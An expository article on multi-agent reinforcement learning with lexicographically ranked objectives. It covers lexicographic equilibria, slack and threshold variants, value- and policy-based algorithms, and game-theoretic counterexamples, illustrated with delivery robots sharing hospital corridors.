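# Learning dynamics when several reinforcement learners each optimise lexically ordered objectives

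## What does it mean for several learners to rank their objectives?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Agents usually have a single reward to maximise. A learner with lexically ordered objectives instead has a ranked list, and it improves a lower objective only where this doesn't worsen the higher ones, or worsens them very little. When several such learners share an environment, whether a change in one learner's behaviour worsens its higher objectives depends on what the others are doing, which keeps changing.

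Two delivery robots, A and B, might share a hospital's corridors. Each should avoid collisions first and save time second. A robot's *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a robot that meets the other at a doorway might drive on with probability 0.9 and otherwise wait. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards it collects over a run, usually with later rewards discounted, and its *expected return* is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

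The standard model for two or more such agents is the *Markov game*, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) defines the game as a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each agent. The next state and the rewards depend on the joint action, meaning what all the agents do at once, so A's reward for entering a doorway depends on whether B enters it too. In the multi-objective version, each agent receives several rewards at every step. Here, each robot loses a point for a collision and, on a separate tally, a point for every second that passes.

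### Best responses, tier by tier

A lexical (or lexicographic) order ranks outcomes the way words are ordered in a dictionary. In the notation of *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), a list of values u beats a list v if uₖ > vₖ at some position k and the two lists agree at every earlier position. Each position is a *tier*, and tier 1 is the highest. If tier 1 is avoiding collisions and tier 2 is saving time, a five-minute trip with a 1.0% risk of collision beats a one-minute trip with a 1.1% risk.

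With several agents, a policy has no value on its own. Write π for A's policy, σ for the policies of everyone else, and J₁(π, σ) and J₂(π, σ) for A's expected returns on the two tiers. Then define, in order:

- V₁(σ) = the highest J₁(π, σ) that any policy π can reach;
- P₁(σ) = the set of all π with J₁(π, σ) = V₁(σ);
- P₂(σ) = the set of those π in P₁(σ) with the highest J₂(π, σ).

P₁(σ) is A's permitted set, the policies from which A may choose when optimising tier 2. Any policy in P₂(σ) is a *lexicographic best response* to σ, meaning that it is best on tier 2 among the policies that are best on tier 1 against the others' current policies. Each further tier narrows the set in the same way. A *lexicographic equilibrium* is a joint policy in which every agent plays a lexicographic best response to the rest, so for the two robots π_A lies in A's set P₂(π_B) and π_B lies in B's set P₂(π_A).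 Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) use the same construction in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, where they rank a moral objective above an individual one and call the result a "best-ethical equilibrium".

A lexical order has to rank every pair of objectives. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) drop that requirement in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*. In one of their illustrations, two robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Avoiding a collision comes first, but keeping a good clearance and staying inside the marked area have no order between them, so swerving over the line and squeezing past are incomparable. They also restate a result about equilibria: making agents' preferences more specific can remove equilibria but never create new ones.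 Adding a second tier makes preferences more specific, so every lexicographic equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the game in which only tier 1 counts, but the result does not guarantee that any equilibrium of that game survives the addition.

### Strict order, slack and threshold

The definitions above describe a strict order, in which any loss on tier 1 rules a policy out. Two softer versions are also in use and are easy to confuse.

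*Slack* is a tolerance below the best achievable value. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) keep every policy whose tier-1 return is within ε of the best, which here means J₁(π, σ) ≥ V₁(σ) − ε, and then do the same on the next tier with the remaining policies. A *threshold* is a fixed level τ beyond which more of the objective no longer counts, so any two policies with J₁ at or above τ tie on tier 1. In an example from Tercan and Prabhu's *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), "at most 20% slower than the fastest possible trip" is slack, and "in 30 minutes" is a threshold.

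An example with invented numbers shows how a strict order, a slack and a threshold can lead to different choices once there is a second robot. Robot A must pass a blind corner. It can go past at full speed (Fast, 20 seconds), creep past (Slow, 30 seconds) or take another corridor that rejoins the first one later (Detour, 50 seconds). Robot B either keeps to its own side, which leaves no risk of collision on any route, or cuts the corner to save five seconds. When B cuts the corner, the risk of a collision is 12% for Fast, 4% for Slow and 2% for Detour. If B cuts it on only half its trips, these risks halve. The table gives the route A should take under a strict order, under a slack of 3 percentage points, and under a threshold that treats any risk up to 3% as good enough.

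| B cuts the corner | Strict order | Slack of 3 points | Threshold of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| on 1 trip in 10 | Detour | Fast | Fast |
| on 1 trip in 2 | Detour | Slow | Slow |
| on every trip | Detour | Slow | Detour |

(This assumes that A commits to one route. If it may randomise, it will mix in some of a faster route until it has used up the slack or the margin under the threshold.)

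In the bottom row, slack lets A run a 4% risk because the best it could do against this B is 2%. The threshold stays the same. Now suppose B gets worse still, so that Detour carries a risk of 5% and Slow 7%. The robot with slack keeps moving slowly past the corner. For the robot with the threshold, no route is good enough, so tier 1 alone decides and it takes the safest route available. Slack therefore lowers the absolute standard of safety as the other robots get worse, while a threshold keeps the standard fixed but may be impossible to meet.

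Skalse and colleagues say an advantage of lexicographic methods is that the designer doesn't need to know beforehand how much safety the environment allows. This advantage should grow with the number of learners, because the attainable level of safety then shifts during training, and a threshold chosen for one set of partners may be trivial or impossible to meet with another.

### A permitted set that moves

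All of this follows because A's tier-1 value, V₁(σ), depends on the other agents' policies as well as its own. If their policies stay fixed, A faces an ordinary single-agent problem and its best tier-1 value is a fixed number, but that number changes when their policies do. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about unranked objectives, using two neighbouring traffic lights. Each controller trades the number of cars it lets through against fairness between its queues. Cars leaving one junction join the queues of the other, so whether a controller can raise throughput without hurting fairness depends on its neighbour's signal plan. The paper therefore argues that one cannot work out each agent's efficient policies separately and then combine them.

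The simplest way to train several agents, *independent learning*, ignores this. Each agent runs its own single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the method reuses existing code, needs no central component and copes with many agents. But it relies on the false assumption that the environment each agent faces stays the same. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate the resulting *non-stationarity*, or "moving target problem", with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best reply to an opponent that always plays rock, but once the opponent starts to adapt, the best reply changes even though the rules stay the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can rise or fall while its own policy stays fixed,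 so the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms no longer hold.

Lexicographic learners have this trouble on every tier, and they also have one that learners with a single reward do not. A small shift in B's policy only slightly changes A's expected return from any given policy and the best return across all policies, but it can abruptly change A's permitted set. In the corner example, if B never cuts the corner, all three routes tie at zero risk and A may take the 20-second one. If B cuts it once in a thousand trips, the risks become 0.012%, 0.004% and 0.002%. A strict order then permits only Detour, and A's best permitted travel time rises from 20 seconds to 50.

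This matters in practice because learners explore. Cutting the corner raises the risk of a collision whatever A does, so B's best response is always to keep to its side. The example therefore has exactly one lexicographic equilibrium, in which B keeps to its side and A goes past at full speed. But while B is still learning, it will try the corner now and then, and as long as it does, a strictly ordered A that judges the risks correctly stays on the detour. A would also struggle to judge those risks. If B cuts the corner once in a hundred trips, Slow and Detour differ by two collisions in 10,000 trips. A would need tens of thousands of trips on each route to detect that difference, and B would probably have changed again by then. With a slack of 3 points, A may go past at full speed as soon as B cuts the corner on fewer than three trips in ten. Among several learners, slack therefore also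 lets each one tolerate some of the noise caused by the others.

### Shared and private top tiers

In the corner example, a collision involves both robots and counts the same for each. A and B therefore have the same J₁, and the top tier is *shared*. Anything A does to raise J₁ also raises it for B. The two can still fail to coordinate, as when both dodge to the same side, but their interests don't conflict on tier 1. In their review of games with ordered objectives, Lercher and colleagues describe urban driving games of this sort, where a common collision-avoidance objective takes strict priority over each driver's individual costs.

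When top tiers are *private*, each agent has its own first objective. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil (2024) model an ambulance and a passenger car on a highway. The ambulance ranks reaching its destination above obeying the speed limit, the car ranks them the other way round, and a hard constraint forbids collisions. In the solution they compute, the ambulance slows down to avoid hitting the car, and the car temporarily breaks the speed limit, its own top priority, to get clear of the ambulance. One agent's pursuit of its first objective has made the other do worse on its own first objective, which cannot happen when the two share a single tier 1.

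Agents can also share a reward rule while each keeps its own total. For Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, the moral objective is social in the sense that every agent gets the same moral reward for the same action, but each agent adds up only its own rewards. Suppose the hospital fines each robot for the collisions that *it* causes. Both robots are under the same rule, but their fines are counted separately, so A might avoid fines by driving in a way that leaves B to cause the accidents. We should therefore treat such a game as one with private objectives when we ask who gains and who loses.

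### Why rank objectives at all?

The usual alternative is *scalarisation*, which combines the objectives into one weighted sum that any standard algorithm can maximise. Tercan and Prabhu object that the weights are hard to choose when the objectives have units as different as money, time and carbon emissions. Lercher and colleagues add that changing even one weight can alter the behaviour in ways that are hard to predict or audit. With a ranking, the designer does not have to decide how much of one objective is worth a given amount of another. *LPPG-RL* (2025), an algorithm for a single learner, gives driving as a natural case for ranking, with collision avoidance first, lane keeping second and speed third.

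There is also a mathematical reason, as Shakerinava and colleagues recall, which is that a single scale cannot always represent a lexicographic order. They trace this to continuity, an axiom of expected utility theory. It requires that for any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle option. If one outcome is so bad that no gain makes up for even the smallest chance of it, no such gamble exists.

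In the corner example, suppose A minimises its travel time plus w seconds for each percentage point of collision risk. If B cuts the corner on half its trips, A prefers Detour to Slow only when w is above 20. If B does so on one trip in a hundred, w has to be above 1,000, and this threshold grows without limit as B becomes more careful. A weight that reproduces the ranking against one partner therefore fails against another. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a finite weight suffices if every agent has a *dominant* policy in a lexical sense, meaning one that is best on the moral tier whatever the others do and best for the agent itself among the moral policies. A has no such policy at the corner, because the choice between Fast and Detour depends on what B does.

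The same arithmetic can also be an argument against strict ranking. A robot with strictly ranked objectives takes 20 extra seconds to avoid two collisions in 10,000 trips, and it would take 20 extra minutes for the same reduction. Few hospitals would want that, which is a good reason to allow slack or set a threshold.

Few works study several lexicographic learners directly. Skalse and colleagues study a single learner. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (2025) ranks costs for many robots, but a single solver plans all their paths and no learning is involved. Lee and colleagues compute equilibria from preferences known in advance, and they describe existing results for self-interested agents with ranked preferences as very limited. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues train independent learners, but on a weighted sum designed to reproduce the ranking.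 Tercan and Prabhu mention one earlier use of thresholded learning with several agents. Most conclusions about stability and convergence therefore have to come from related work, above all game theory and research on learning under constraints.

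## How does a single learner pursue objectives in strict order?

While robot B's policy stays fixed, robot A's problem has a simple solution. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in any finite, discounted environment with a single learner, some policy that assigns one action to each state is lexicographically optimal from every starting state. In constrained problems, where the agent maximises one reward while keeping another above a set level, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. A learner with strictly ranked objectives only has to find the right action in each state, and Skalse and colleagues give two families of algorithms for doing so. One learns the values of actions, and the other adjusts the policy directly.

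### Filtering actions by value

The value-based family extends Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The lexicographic version keeps one such Q-function for each tier and repeats four steps:

1. Start with all the actions available in the current state s.
2. Find the highest Q₁ among them and discard every action whose Q₁ is more than a tolerance τ below it.
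3. Filter the remaining actions by Q₂ in the same way, then by Q₃ and so on, and pick at random among the survivors. With a small probability that shrinks over time, ignore the filters and try any action.
4. Observe the rewards and the next state s′, and update every Q-function:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Qᵢ(s, a) + α · [Rᵢ + γᵢ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, Rᵢ the reward on tier i and γᵢ the discount factor. The maximum runs only over actions a′ that survive the filters of all higher tiers in s′. (Many papers use τ for a threshold. Below, τ is always the tolerance and c a threshold.)

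Suppose B cuts the blind corner on half its trips and A has just arrived there. Q₁ is minus the probability of a collision and Q₂ is minus the travel time in seconds.

| Action | Q₁ | Q₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | −0.06 | −20 |
| Slow | −0.02 | −30 |
| Detour | −0.01 | −50 |

With τ = 0.03, the cut-off on tier 1 is −0.01 − 0.03 = −0.04. Fast falls below it, and the learner chooses Slow over Detour on tier 2. With τ = 0.005, only Detour meets the tier 1 cut-off.

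The update rule carries this restriction back to earlier states. Suppose A is at a lift ten seconds before the corner, its estimate of Q₂ for driving on is −45, α is 0.1 and there is no discounting. With τ = 0.03, the best permitted continuation is Slow, so the target is −10 − 30 = −40 and the new estimate is −44.5. A learner that optimised only time would assume Fast, with a target of −30, so its estimate would move towards the value of a trip that A's filter excludes.

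A single τ is a poor fit for tiers measured in different units, since 0.03 means three percentage points of risk on tier 1 but three hundredths of a second on tier 2. The general version by Skalse and colleagues therefore allows a different tolerance on each tier, or one proportional to the best Q-value. Their safety experiments used 5% of that value in two environments and 0.1% in a third. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes the same kind of filter but sets the tolerance to zero on the last tier, where there is no lower objective to benefit from a larger one.

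### When does the filter pick the right actions?

Skalse and colleagues prove that the value-based algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- All rewards are bounded.
- The discount factors are below 1, or every policy eventually ends the run.
- The learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. This also requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often.
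- The tolerance is above zero and smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of two actions, in any state and on any tier.

The condition on the tolerance is the hardest to meet. If τ were zero, noise would decide which of two equally good actions tier 2 gets to choose from, because their estimates are almost never exactly equal. If τ were larger than the smallest gap, worse actions could pass as ties. At the corner the gap between Slow and Detour is 0.01, so a tolerance of 0.03 lets A go Slow where a strict order demands Detour. (The "smallest gap" has to mean the smallest one other than zero. Without exact ties on tier 1, a strict order would leave tier 2 nothing to decide.)

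Skalse and colleagues concede that a designer generally can't know this gap in advance. Letting τ shrink to zero during training should help, but only if it shrinks more slowly than the estimation errors. They leave open the problem of proving that such a schedule works.

The proof goes tier by tier. On tier 1 the rule is ordinary Q-learning, so Q₁ converges. Once its errors are small enough, the first filter keeps exactly the right actions and stops changing. Q₂ is then in effect learning in a smaller environment with only those actions, so the usual argument applies again. With a gap g, the errors must be below τ/2 to keep tied actions in and below (g − τ)/2 to keep worse ones out. The best choice at the corner is therefore τ = 0.005, which requires A's estimate of each collision risk to be accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point.

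A weaker guarantee holds for a tolerance τ of any size. In the long run, the learner's return on each of the top two tiers is at most τ/(1 − γ) below that of the lexicographically optimal policy. Each decision can lose up to τ, and the discounted losses τ + γτ + γ²τ + … sum to τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 10.

That loss can be everything the learner had to gain. Skalse and colleagues show that the bound is tight using an environment with one state and two actions. One action gives a tier-1 reward of τ at every step, and the other gives none. With the numbers above, always taking the rewarded action returns 10, while taking the unrewarded action once and the rewarded one ever after returns 9.9. The two Q₁-values differ by only 0.1, so both actions pass the filter. But the value of 9.9 is correct only if the learner takes the rewarded action from the next step on. If tier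 2 favours the unrewarded action, the learner takes that action at every step and ends with a tier-1 return of zero.

A tolerance on actions is therefore much looser than a slack of the same size on the whole policy. To guarantee a total loss of at most ε, the designer needs to set the action tolerance to τ = ε(1 − γ). If ε is 3 percentage points and γ = 0.99, τ is 0.0003.

There is no such bound for tier 3 and below, because an action permitted only because of the tolerance can have any consequences for those tiers. The policy may also never settle. If an action is exactly τ worse than the best one, small errors can keep moving it in and out of the permitted set. Skalse and colleagues think this is unlikely, which seems right as long as the environment stays fixed.

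### Adjusting the policy under constraints

The policy-based family doesn't compare actions one by one. It represents the policy by a set of parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, and measures performance on tier i by a function Kᵢ(θ). The learner first maximises K₁ and records the level it reached, k₁. For each later tier it then solves:

maximise Kᵢ(θ) subject to Kⱼ(θ) ≥ kⱼ − τ for every j < i

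It does so by turning the constraints into penalties:

Lᵢ(θ, λ) = Kᵢ(θ) + Σⱼ λⱼ · (Kⱼ(θ) − kⱼ + τ)

Each λⱼ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a learned weight on one constraint. The learner moves θ in the direction that raises Lᵢ and updates λⱼ to max(0, λⱼ + η · (kⱼ − τ − Kⱼ(θ))), where η is a learning rate. The weight rises while tier j is below its permitted level and falls while it is above.

At the corner, k₁ is −0.01, so with τ = 0.03 A may run a risk of up to 4%. The multiplier is measured in seconds per percentage point of risk, and the learner minimises trip time plus the multiplier times the risk. When the multiplier is below 2.5, this sum is lower for Fast, so A runs a 6% risk and the multiplier rises. Just above 2.5, the sum is lower for Slow, so the risk is 2% and the multiplier falls. The multiplier ends up around 2.5, and the best policy is to take each route half the time, with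 an average trip of 25 seconds and a risk of exactly 4%. The value-based learner with the same tolerance always goes Slow, which takes 30 seconds at a 2% risk. The multiplier therefore acts as the weight in a weighted sum, but the learner finds its value by itself.

Solving these problems one after another would be slow, so Skalse and colleagues solve them all at once, using different learning rates. The critics, which estimate the value of the current policy, learn fastest. The policy update for tier 1 is next fastest, then the one for tier 2, and so on, and each set of multipliers changes more slowly than the policy update it constrains. The ratio of each rate to the next faster one goes to zero, so tier 1 has in effect already converged when tier 2 makes its small steps, and tier 2 is effectively constant while tier 1 learns.

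If the single-reward algorithm underlying this scheme reaches a local or global optimum, the ranked version reaches the corresponding lexicographic optimum, up to an error that depends on how much the networks can represent. The proof requires τ to shrink to zero, so it covers a strict order but not a permanent slack. One version of the scheme builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update. This lexicographic PPO also has a multi-agent version.

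Both families aim to produce a safe final policy but do not guarantee safety during training. In one experiment by Skalse and colleagues, a car had to cross a busy intersection, with avoiding collisions on tier 1 and reaching the destination on tier 2. All the algorithms they tried collided about as often as an agent acting at random, but still got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. It is rather worrying when avoiding collisions is ranked first, because if tier 1 is too hard to learn, tier 2 determines what the agent learns to do.

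### Why thresholds break Q-learning

An older method, *thresholded lexicographic Q-learning*, goes back to Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári in 1998. In Li and Czarnecki's version, from *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the learner caps each Q-value at a threshold. For the first objective, it compares actions by min(c, Q₁) instead of Q₁, where c is the threshold. All actions with Q₁ at or above c tie, and the learner uses the next objective to choose among them.

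The method is not guaranteed to converge. Tercan and Prabhu trace this to the Bellman equation, on which Q-learning relies. Under this equation, the best value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted best value of the next state, so the best plan from one state contains the best plan from the next. Thresholds break this property. Suppose a trip should take at most 30 minutes and A has already used 25. A route that needs 20 more minutes has a value of −20, which is above the threshold of −30 even though the whole trip will take 45 minutes, because Q-values include only future rewards. Tercan and Prabhu credit Vamplew and colleagues with showing this kind of failure, which occurs when tier-1 rewards arrive before the end of an episode.

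They add a second kind, using a maze in which tier 1 gives a reward only at the goal and tier 2 penalises stepping on bad tiles. With discounting, only the move into the goal reaches the threshold. Everywhere else, all actions fall short, so tier 1 alone determines the choice and the learner ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action reaches the threshold because the learner could still go to the goal later, so it never has to go.

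A lower threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the reward is 1, γ = 0.9 and c = 0.8, and the learner compares true Q-values with c. Any move that leaves it within two steps of the goal then meets the threshold, because 0.9² = 0.81. If the only path to the goal crosses a bad tile, the learner can move back and forth near the goal forever. As with the tolerance, the learner passes each test on the assumption that it will act correctly from the next step on.

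### Projecting gradients

Much of the recent work compares gradients instead of action values. The gradient gᵢ is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises objective i fastest. Two objectives conflict when g₁ · g₂ is negative, because a step along g₂ then lowers tier 1. *ORPG* (2026) gives the usual correction for two objectives, which removes the conflicting part of the lower gradient:

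g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁ · g₂) · g₁ / ‖g₁‖²

For example, if g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 3), then g₁ · g₂ = −2 and g₂′ = (0, 3). A very small step along (0, 3) raises tier 2 and leaves tier 1 practically unchanged. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) trains robots with the same one-sided rule, which adjusts only the lower-priority gradients.

*LPPG-RL* extends the rule to any number of tiers. It chooses the update direction d closest to the gradient of the lowest tier, subject to gᵢ · d ≥ −εᵢ for every tier, with εᵢ = 0 by default. The designer does not have to tune thresholds to the scale of the rewards, which according to the paper is necessary in both the policy-based method of Skalse and colleagues and the projection method of Tercan and Prabhu.

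Sometimes the tiers conflict so much that the only update direction left is d = 0. *LPPG-RL* therefore draws a number N at random before each update, considers only the top N tiers, and drops further tiers until a nonzero direction remains. In its tests, an agent had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals. The full algorithm completed these tasks in the right order of priority, while lexicographic PPO failed to avoid the obstacle. Without the random draws, the algorithm favoured the lower-ranked of two goals, because its early data came mostly from states near that goal and gave misleading gradients.

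Projection protects tier 1 only for very small steps. Tercan and Prabhu note that if an objective is strictly concave, any step at right angles to its gradient lowers it. They therefore require the angle between the step and the gradient to be somewhat below 90 degrees. On two mazes of the kinds that thresholded Q-learning fails to solve, their method found policies with a 90% success rate in 7 of 10 runs on one and 4 of 10 on the other. The convergence theorem for *LPPG-RL* requires a step size of at most 2gᵢ · d / (Lᵢ‖d‖²), where Lᵢ is a smoothness constant. But whenever the default projection makes a correction, gᵢ · d is zero for at least one tier, so the theorem, read literally, limits the step size to zero.

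The εᵢ in *LPPG-RL* also differs from the usual slack because it permits a small loss at each update relative to current performance rather than the best achievable value. The losses can therefore add up over many updates.

*Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, Bu and colleagues) bounds a ranked learner's regret, meaning its total shortfall over K episodes. On tier i, regret grows at most like (1 + λ + … + λⁱ⁻¹) · √(d²H⁴K), up to logarithmic factors, where H is the length of an episode, d is the number of features that describe the environment, and λ measures the trade-off between the objectives. The average shortfall per episode therefore goes to zero as K grows, but lower tiers may take longer because their bounds are larger. With λ = 2, the sum in parentheses is 1, 3 and 7 for the first three tiers.

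*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds for a learner trained only on a fixed set of recorded runs. The learner first minimises a safety cost, then raises its reward while a multiplier penalises any cost above a fixed budget. In both phases it stays close to the recorded behaviour.

Nearly all of this work concerns one learner. The overview of priority-aware methods in *DAMPER* (2026) includes only one multi-agent method, FCGrad, which handles conflicts between individual and collective returns. FCGrad has no fixed ranking because it switches the priority between the two according to current returns.

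### Where the guarantees need a fixed environment

The guarantees presuppose an environment that stays the same. This assumption enters at several points, and other learners can upset each of them:

- **Fixed values.** The true value of each action on each tier is a constant, so the estimates have something to converge to.
- **A fixed smallest gap.** A tolerance that is small enough at the start of training is still small enough at the end.
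- **A filter that settles.** Tier 1 stops changing the set of permitted actions at some point, and the convergence argument for tier 2 only starts there.
- **Old experience that stays valid.** With learning rates that shrink towards zero, a learner follows changes in its environment more and more slowly.
- **Attainable levels.** The level kⱼ that the learner recorded for a higher tier stays within reach. If it doesn't, the constraint may have no solution, and the multiplier keeps rising.
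- **A complete order of speeds.** The separated learning rates cover everything that changes during training, so nothing outside the learner moves at a speed of its own.
- **Gradients that still hold.** A direction that was harmless to tier 1 in the last batch of runs is still harmless when the learner takes its step.
- **Representative recordings.** For a learner like the one in *LexiSafe*, the environment responds after training as it did when someone recorded the data.

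## Is there always a stable outcome for such learners to reach?

Several learners can reach a stable outcome only if there is a joint policy in which none of them can do better by changing its own policy alone. When each player has a single reward, such a joint policy is called a *Nash equilibrium*, and John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one, provided the players may randomise. A lexicographic equilibrium applies the same idea to ranked objectives, but Nash's theorem doesn't extend to it, and some very small games have no lexicographic equilibrium.

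### Matching pennies with a bonus

The simplest worked example adds a second tier to matching pennies, a standard two-player game. Row and Column simultaneously choose Heads or Tails. On tier 1, Row wins a point from Column if the choices match and otherwise loses one to Column. On tier 2, each player gets a bonus of 1 for playing Heads, whatever the other does. Each cell below gives the tier-1 payoff and then the bonus.

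| | Column plays Heads | Column plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Heads | Row (1, 1), Column (−1, 1) | Row (−1, 1), Column (1, 0) |
| Row plays Tails | Row (−1, 0), Column (1, 1) | Row (1, 0), Column (−1, 0) |

Any lexicographic equilibrium is also an equilibrium of tier 1 alone. Tier 1 alone has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose Heads half the time. If Column favoured Heads even slightly, Row would always play Heads, Column would then always play Tails, and so on.

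So 50/50 is the only candidate. But when Column plays 50/50, Row's expected tier-1 payoff is zero whatever Row does. All of Row's policies tie on tier 1, so Row chooses by tier 2 and always plays Heads. Column does the same. Column then loses every round and would do better playing Tails, so no joint policy is stable.

At the 50/50 equilibrium of ordinary matching pennies, Row is indifferent between its two actions, so it has no reason of its own to play 50/50 but also no reason to deviate. Its mixture is needed only to keep Column indifferent too. A second-tier objective gives each player a reason to prefer one action when the first tier leaves it indifferent, so the 50/50 mixture is no longer stable. Whether real learners circle, drift or settle near 50/50 in this game is a separate question about their dynamics.

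### Published counterexamples

Fishburn's *On the Foundations of Game Theory* (1971, sometimes cited as 1972) refutes game theorists' long-held belief that ranked preferences cause no trouble of this kind, and traces the belief to a remark from 1954. Fishburn keeps the usual axioms of expected utility except continuity, which leaves what the literature calls non-Archimedean utilities. With finitely many outcomes, such preferences amount to comparing finite lists of expected utilities lexicographically. Fishburn's "equilibrium point" is the two-player case of the lexicographic equilibrium defined earlier.

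Fishburn's games are zero-sum on every tier, so whatever helps one player hurts the other equally. One of them, matching pennies with a tier-2 bonus attached to one of Row's actions, has no equilibrium. Each player still has a cautious strategy, playing each action half the time, that secures the best result they can guarantee. But if Column plays this strategy, Row can take the whole bonus without doing worse on tier 1.

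Another of the games has no stable outcome even though its tier-1 equilibria don't require randomising. Both players choose A or B. Player 1 scores on tier 1 if both choose A and on tier 2 if both choose B, and player 2 wants to prevent these in the same order. Let a be the probability that player 1 chooses A. If a is above zero, player 2 must choose B to protect tier 1, and player 1 then scores on tier 2 with probability 1 − a. If a is zero, tier 1 is no longer at risk, so player 2 switches to A and player 1 gets nothing. Player 1 therefore wants a to be as small as possible but still positive, and there is no smallest positive number. Tier 1 alone has many equilibria (player 2 chooses B and player 1 does anything), but none of them is still an equilibrium when tier 2 is included.

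Some of the classical theory still holds. Fishburn proves that if a two-player zero-sum game of this kind has several equilibria, all are equally good and the players can combine strategies from different ones. But Fishburn concludes that game theory without the continuity axiom looks "rather barren".

*Endogenous games with goals* (Turrini, 2018) reaches the same result in a study of goal-directed artificial agents. Each player has a set of goal outcomes and a payoff. It prefers one randomised joint strategy to another if the first gives a higher probability of a goal outcome, or the same probability and a higher expected payoff. In the counterexample, the goals follow the pattern of matching pennies and every payoff is zero except a single 1 for one player in one cell, which is enough to leave the game without an equilibrium. By Nash's theorem, no ordinary payoff table can therefore represent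 these preferences.

Another case comes from risk management, where a payoff may be a probability distribution and players compare the probabilities of the highest outcome first. *Remarks on the tail order on moment sequences* (2021) gives such a zero-sum game with no equilibrium. The top tier is again matching pennies, now with payoffs of 0.5 and 0.1. When both players mix 50/50, Row gets 0.2 on the next tier, but it could get 0.25 there by always playing its first action. *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) attributes the lack of an equilibrium to the tiers having different mixed equilibria when taken as separate games.

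These are all one-shot games, but a one-shot game is a Markov game with one state and one step, so Markov games with ranked rewards have no general guarantee of a stable outcome either.

### A shared top tier is not enough

In the games above, the players are opponents on tier 1. An equilibrium can also fail to exist when the players share their first objective, as a second worked example shows. Two robots each park in one of three bays around a loop. On tier 1, both want to avoid choosing the same bay. On tier 2, each gets 1 for parking in the next bay clockwise from the other, and robot A gets an extra 0.1 for bay 1, which has a charger.

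When the robots are in different bays, exactly one of them is directly ahead. The other can move to the free bay and be directly ahead instead, without doing worse on tier 1. Randomising over two bays doesn't give an equilibrium either, because a robot whose partner always uses the same bay has a single best choice. Tier 1 has only one other equilibrium, in which both robots pick a bay uniformly at random and collide one time in three. Every bay is then equally risky for A, so A decides by the charger and always picks bay 1. The game therefore has no lexicographic equilibrium, even though both robots have the same tier 1 objective.

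### Slack brings an equilibrium back

If both players in matching pennies have a slack of 0.1 on tier 1, and each plays Heads as often as its slack allows, the game has exactly one equilibrium. Row plays Heads with probability about 0.555 and Column with probability about 0.455.

Because Column plays Tails more often than Heads, Row's best reply on tier 1 is to play Tails every time, for an expected payoff of 0.09. Row actually gets −0.01, which is 0.1 less. Playing Heads more often would earn Row a larger bonus but exceed its slack. Because Row plays Heads more often than Tails, Column's best reply on tier 1 is also to play Tails every time, for an expected payoff of 0.11. Column actually gets 0.01, which is also 0.1 less. Each player uses its whole slack, and neither can do better by changing its own strategy.

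To find these numbers, write x = 2p − 1 for Row's lean towards Heads and y = 1 − 2q for Column's lean towards Tails, where p and q are the probabilities of Heads. With slack ε, the two conditions are:

- y + xy = ε (Row could get y and gets −xy)
- x − xy = ε (Column could get x and gets xy)

Adding them gives x + y = 2ε, and substituting for y gives x² + (1 − 2ε)x − ε = 0. For ε = 0.1, x is 0.110 and y is 0.090.

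The same remedy works in every finite matrix game in which each player has two tiers and positive slack on the first. The argument follows Nash's:

1. Against any fixed policies of the others, a player's permitted set is never empty, because it contains the best tier-1 reply. It is also convex, meaning that a mixture of two permitted policies is permitted, since expected payoffs are linear in the player's own probabilities.
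2. The permitted set moves continuously as the others change. The best tier-1 reply meets the requirement with ε to spare. Mixing a little of it into any permitted policy therefore leaves some room, and the resulting policy remains permitted after a small change by the others.
3. The player maximises a linear tier-2 payoff over this set. Its best replies thus form a convex set as well, and the limit of a sequence of best replies is a best reply to the limit of the others' policies.
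4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash also used, then gives a joint policy in which everyone plays a best reply to everyone else.

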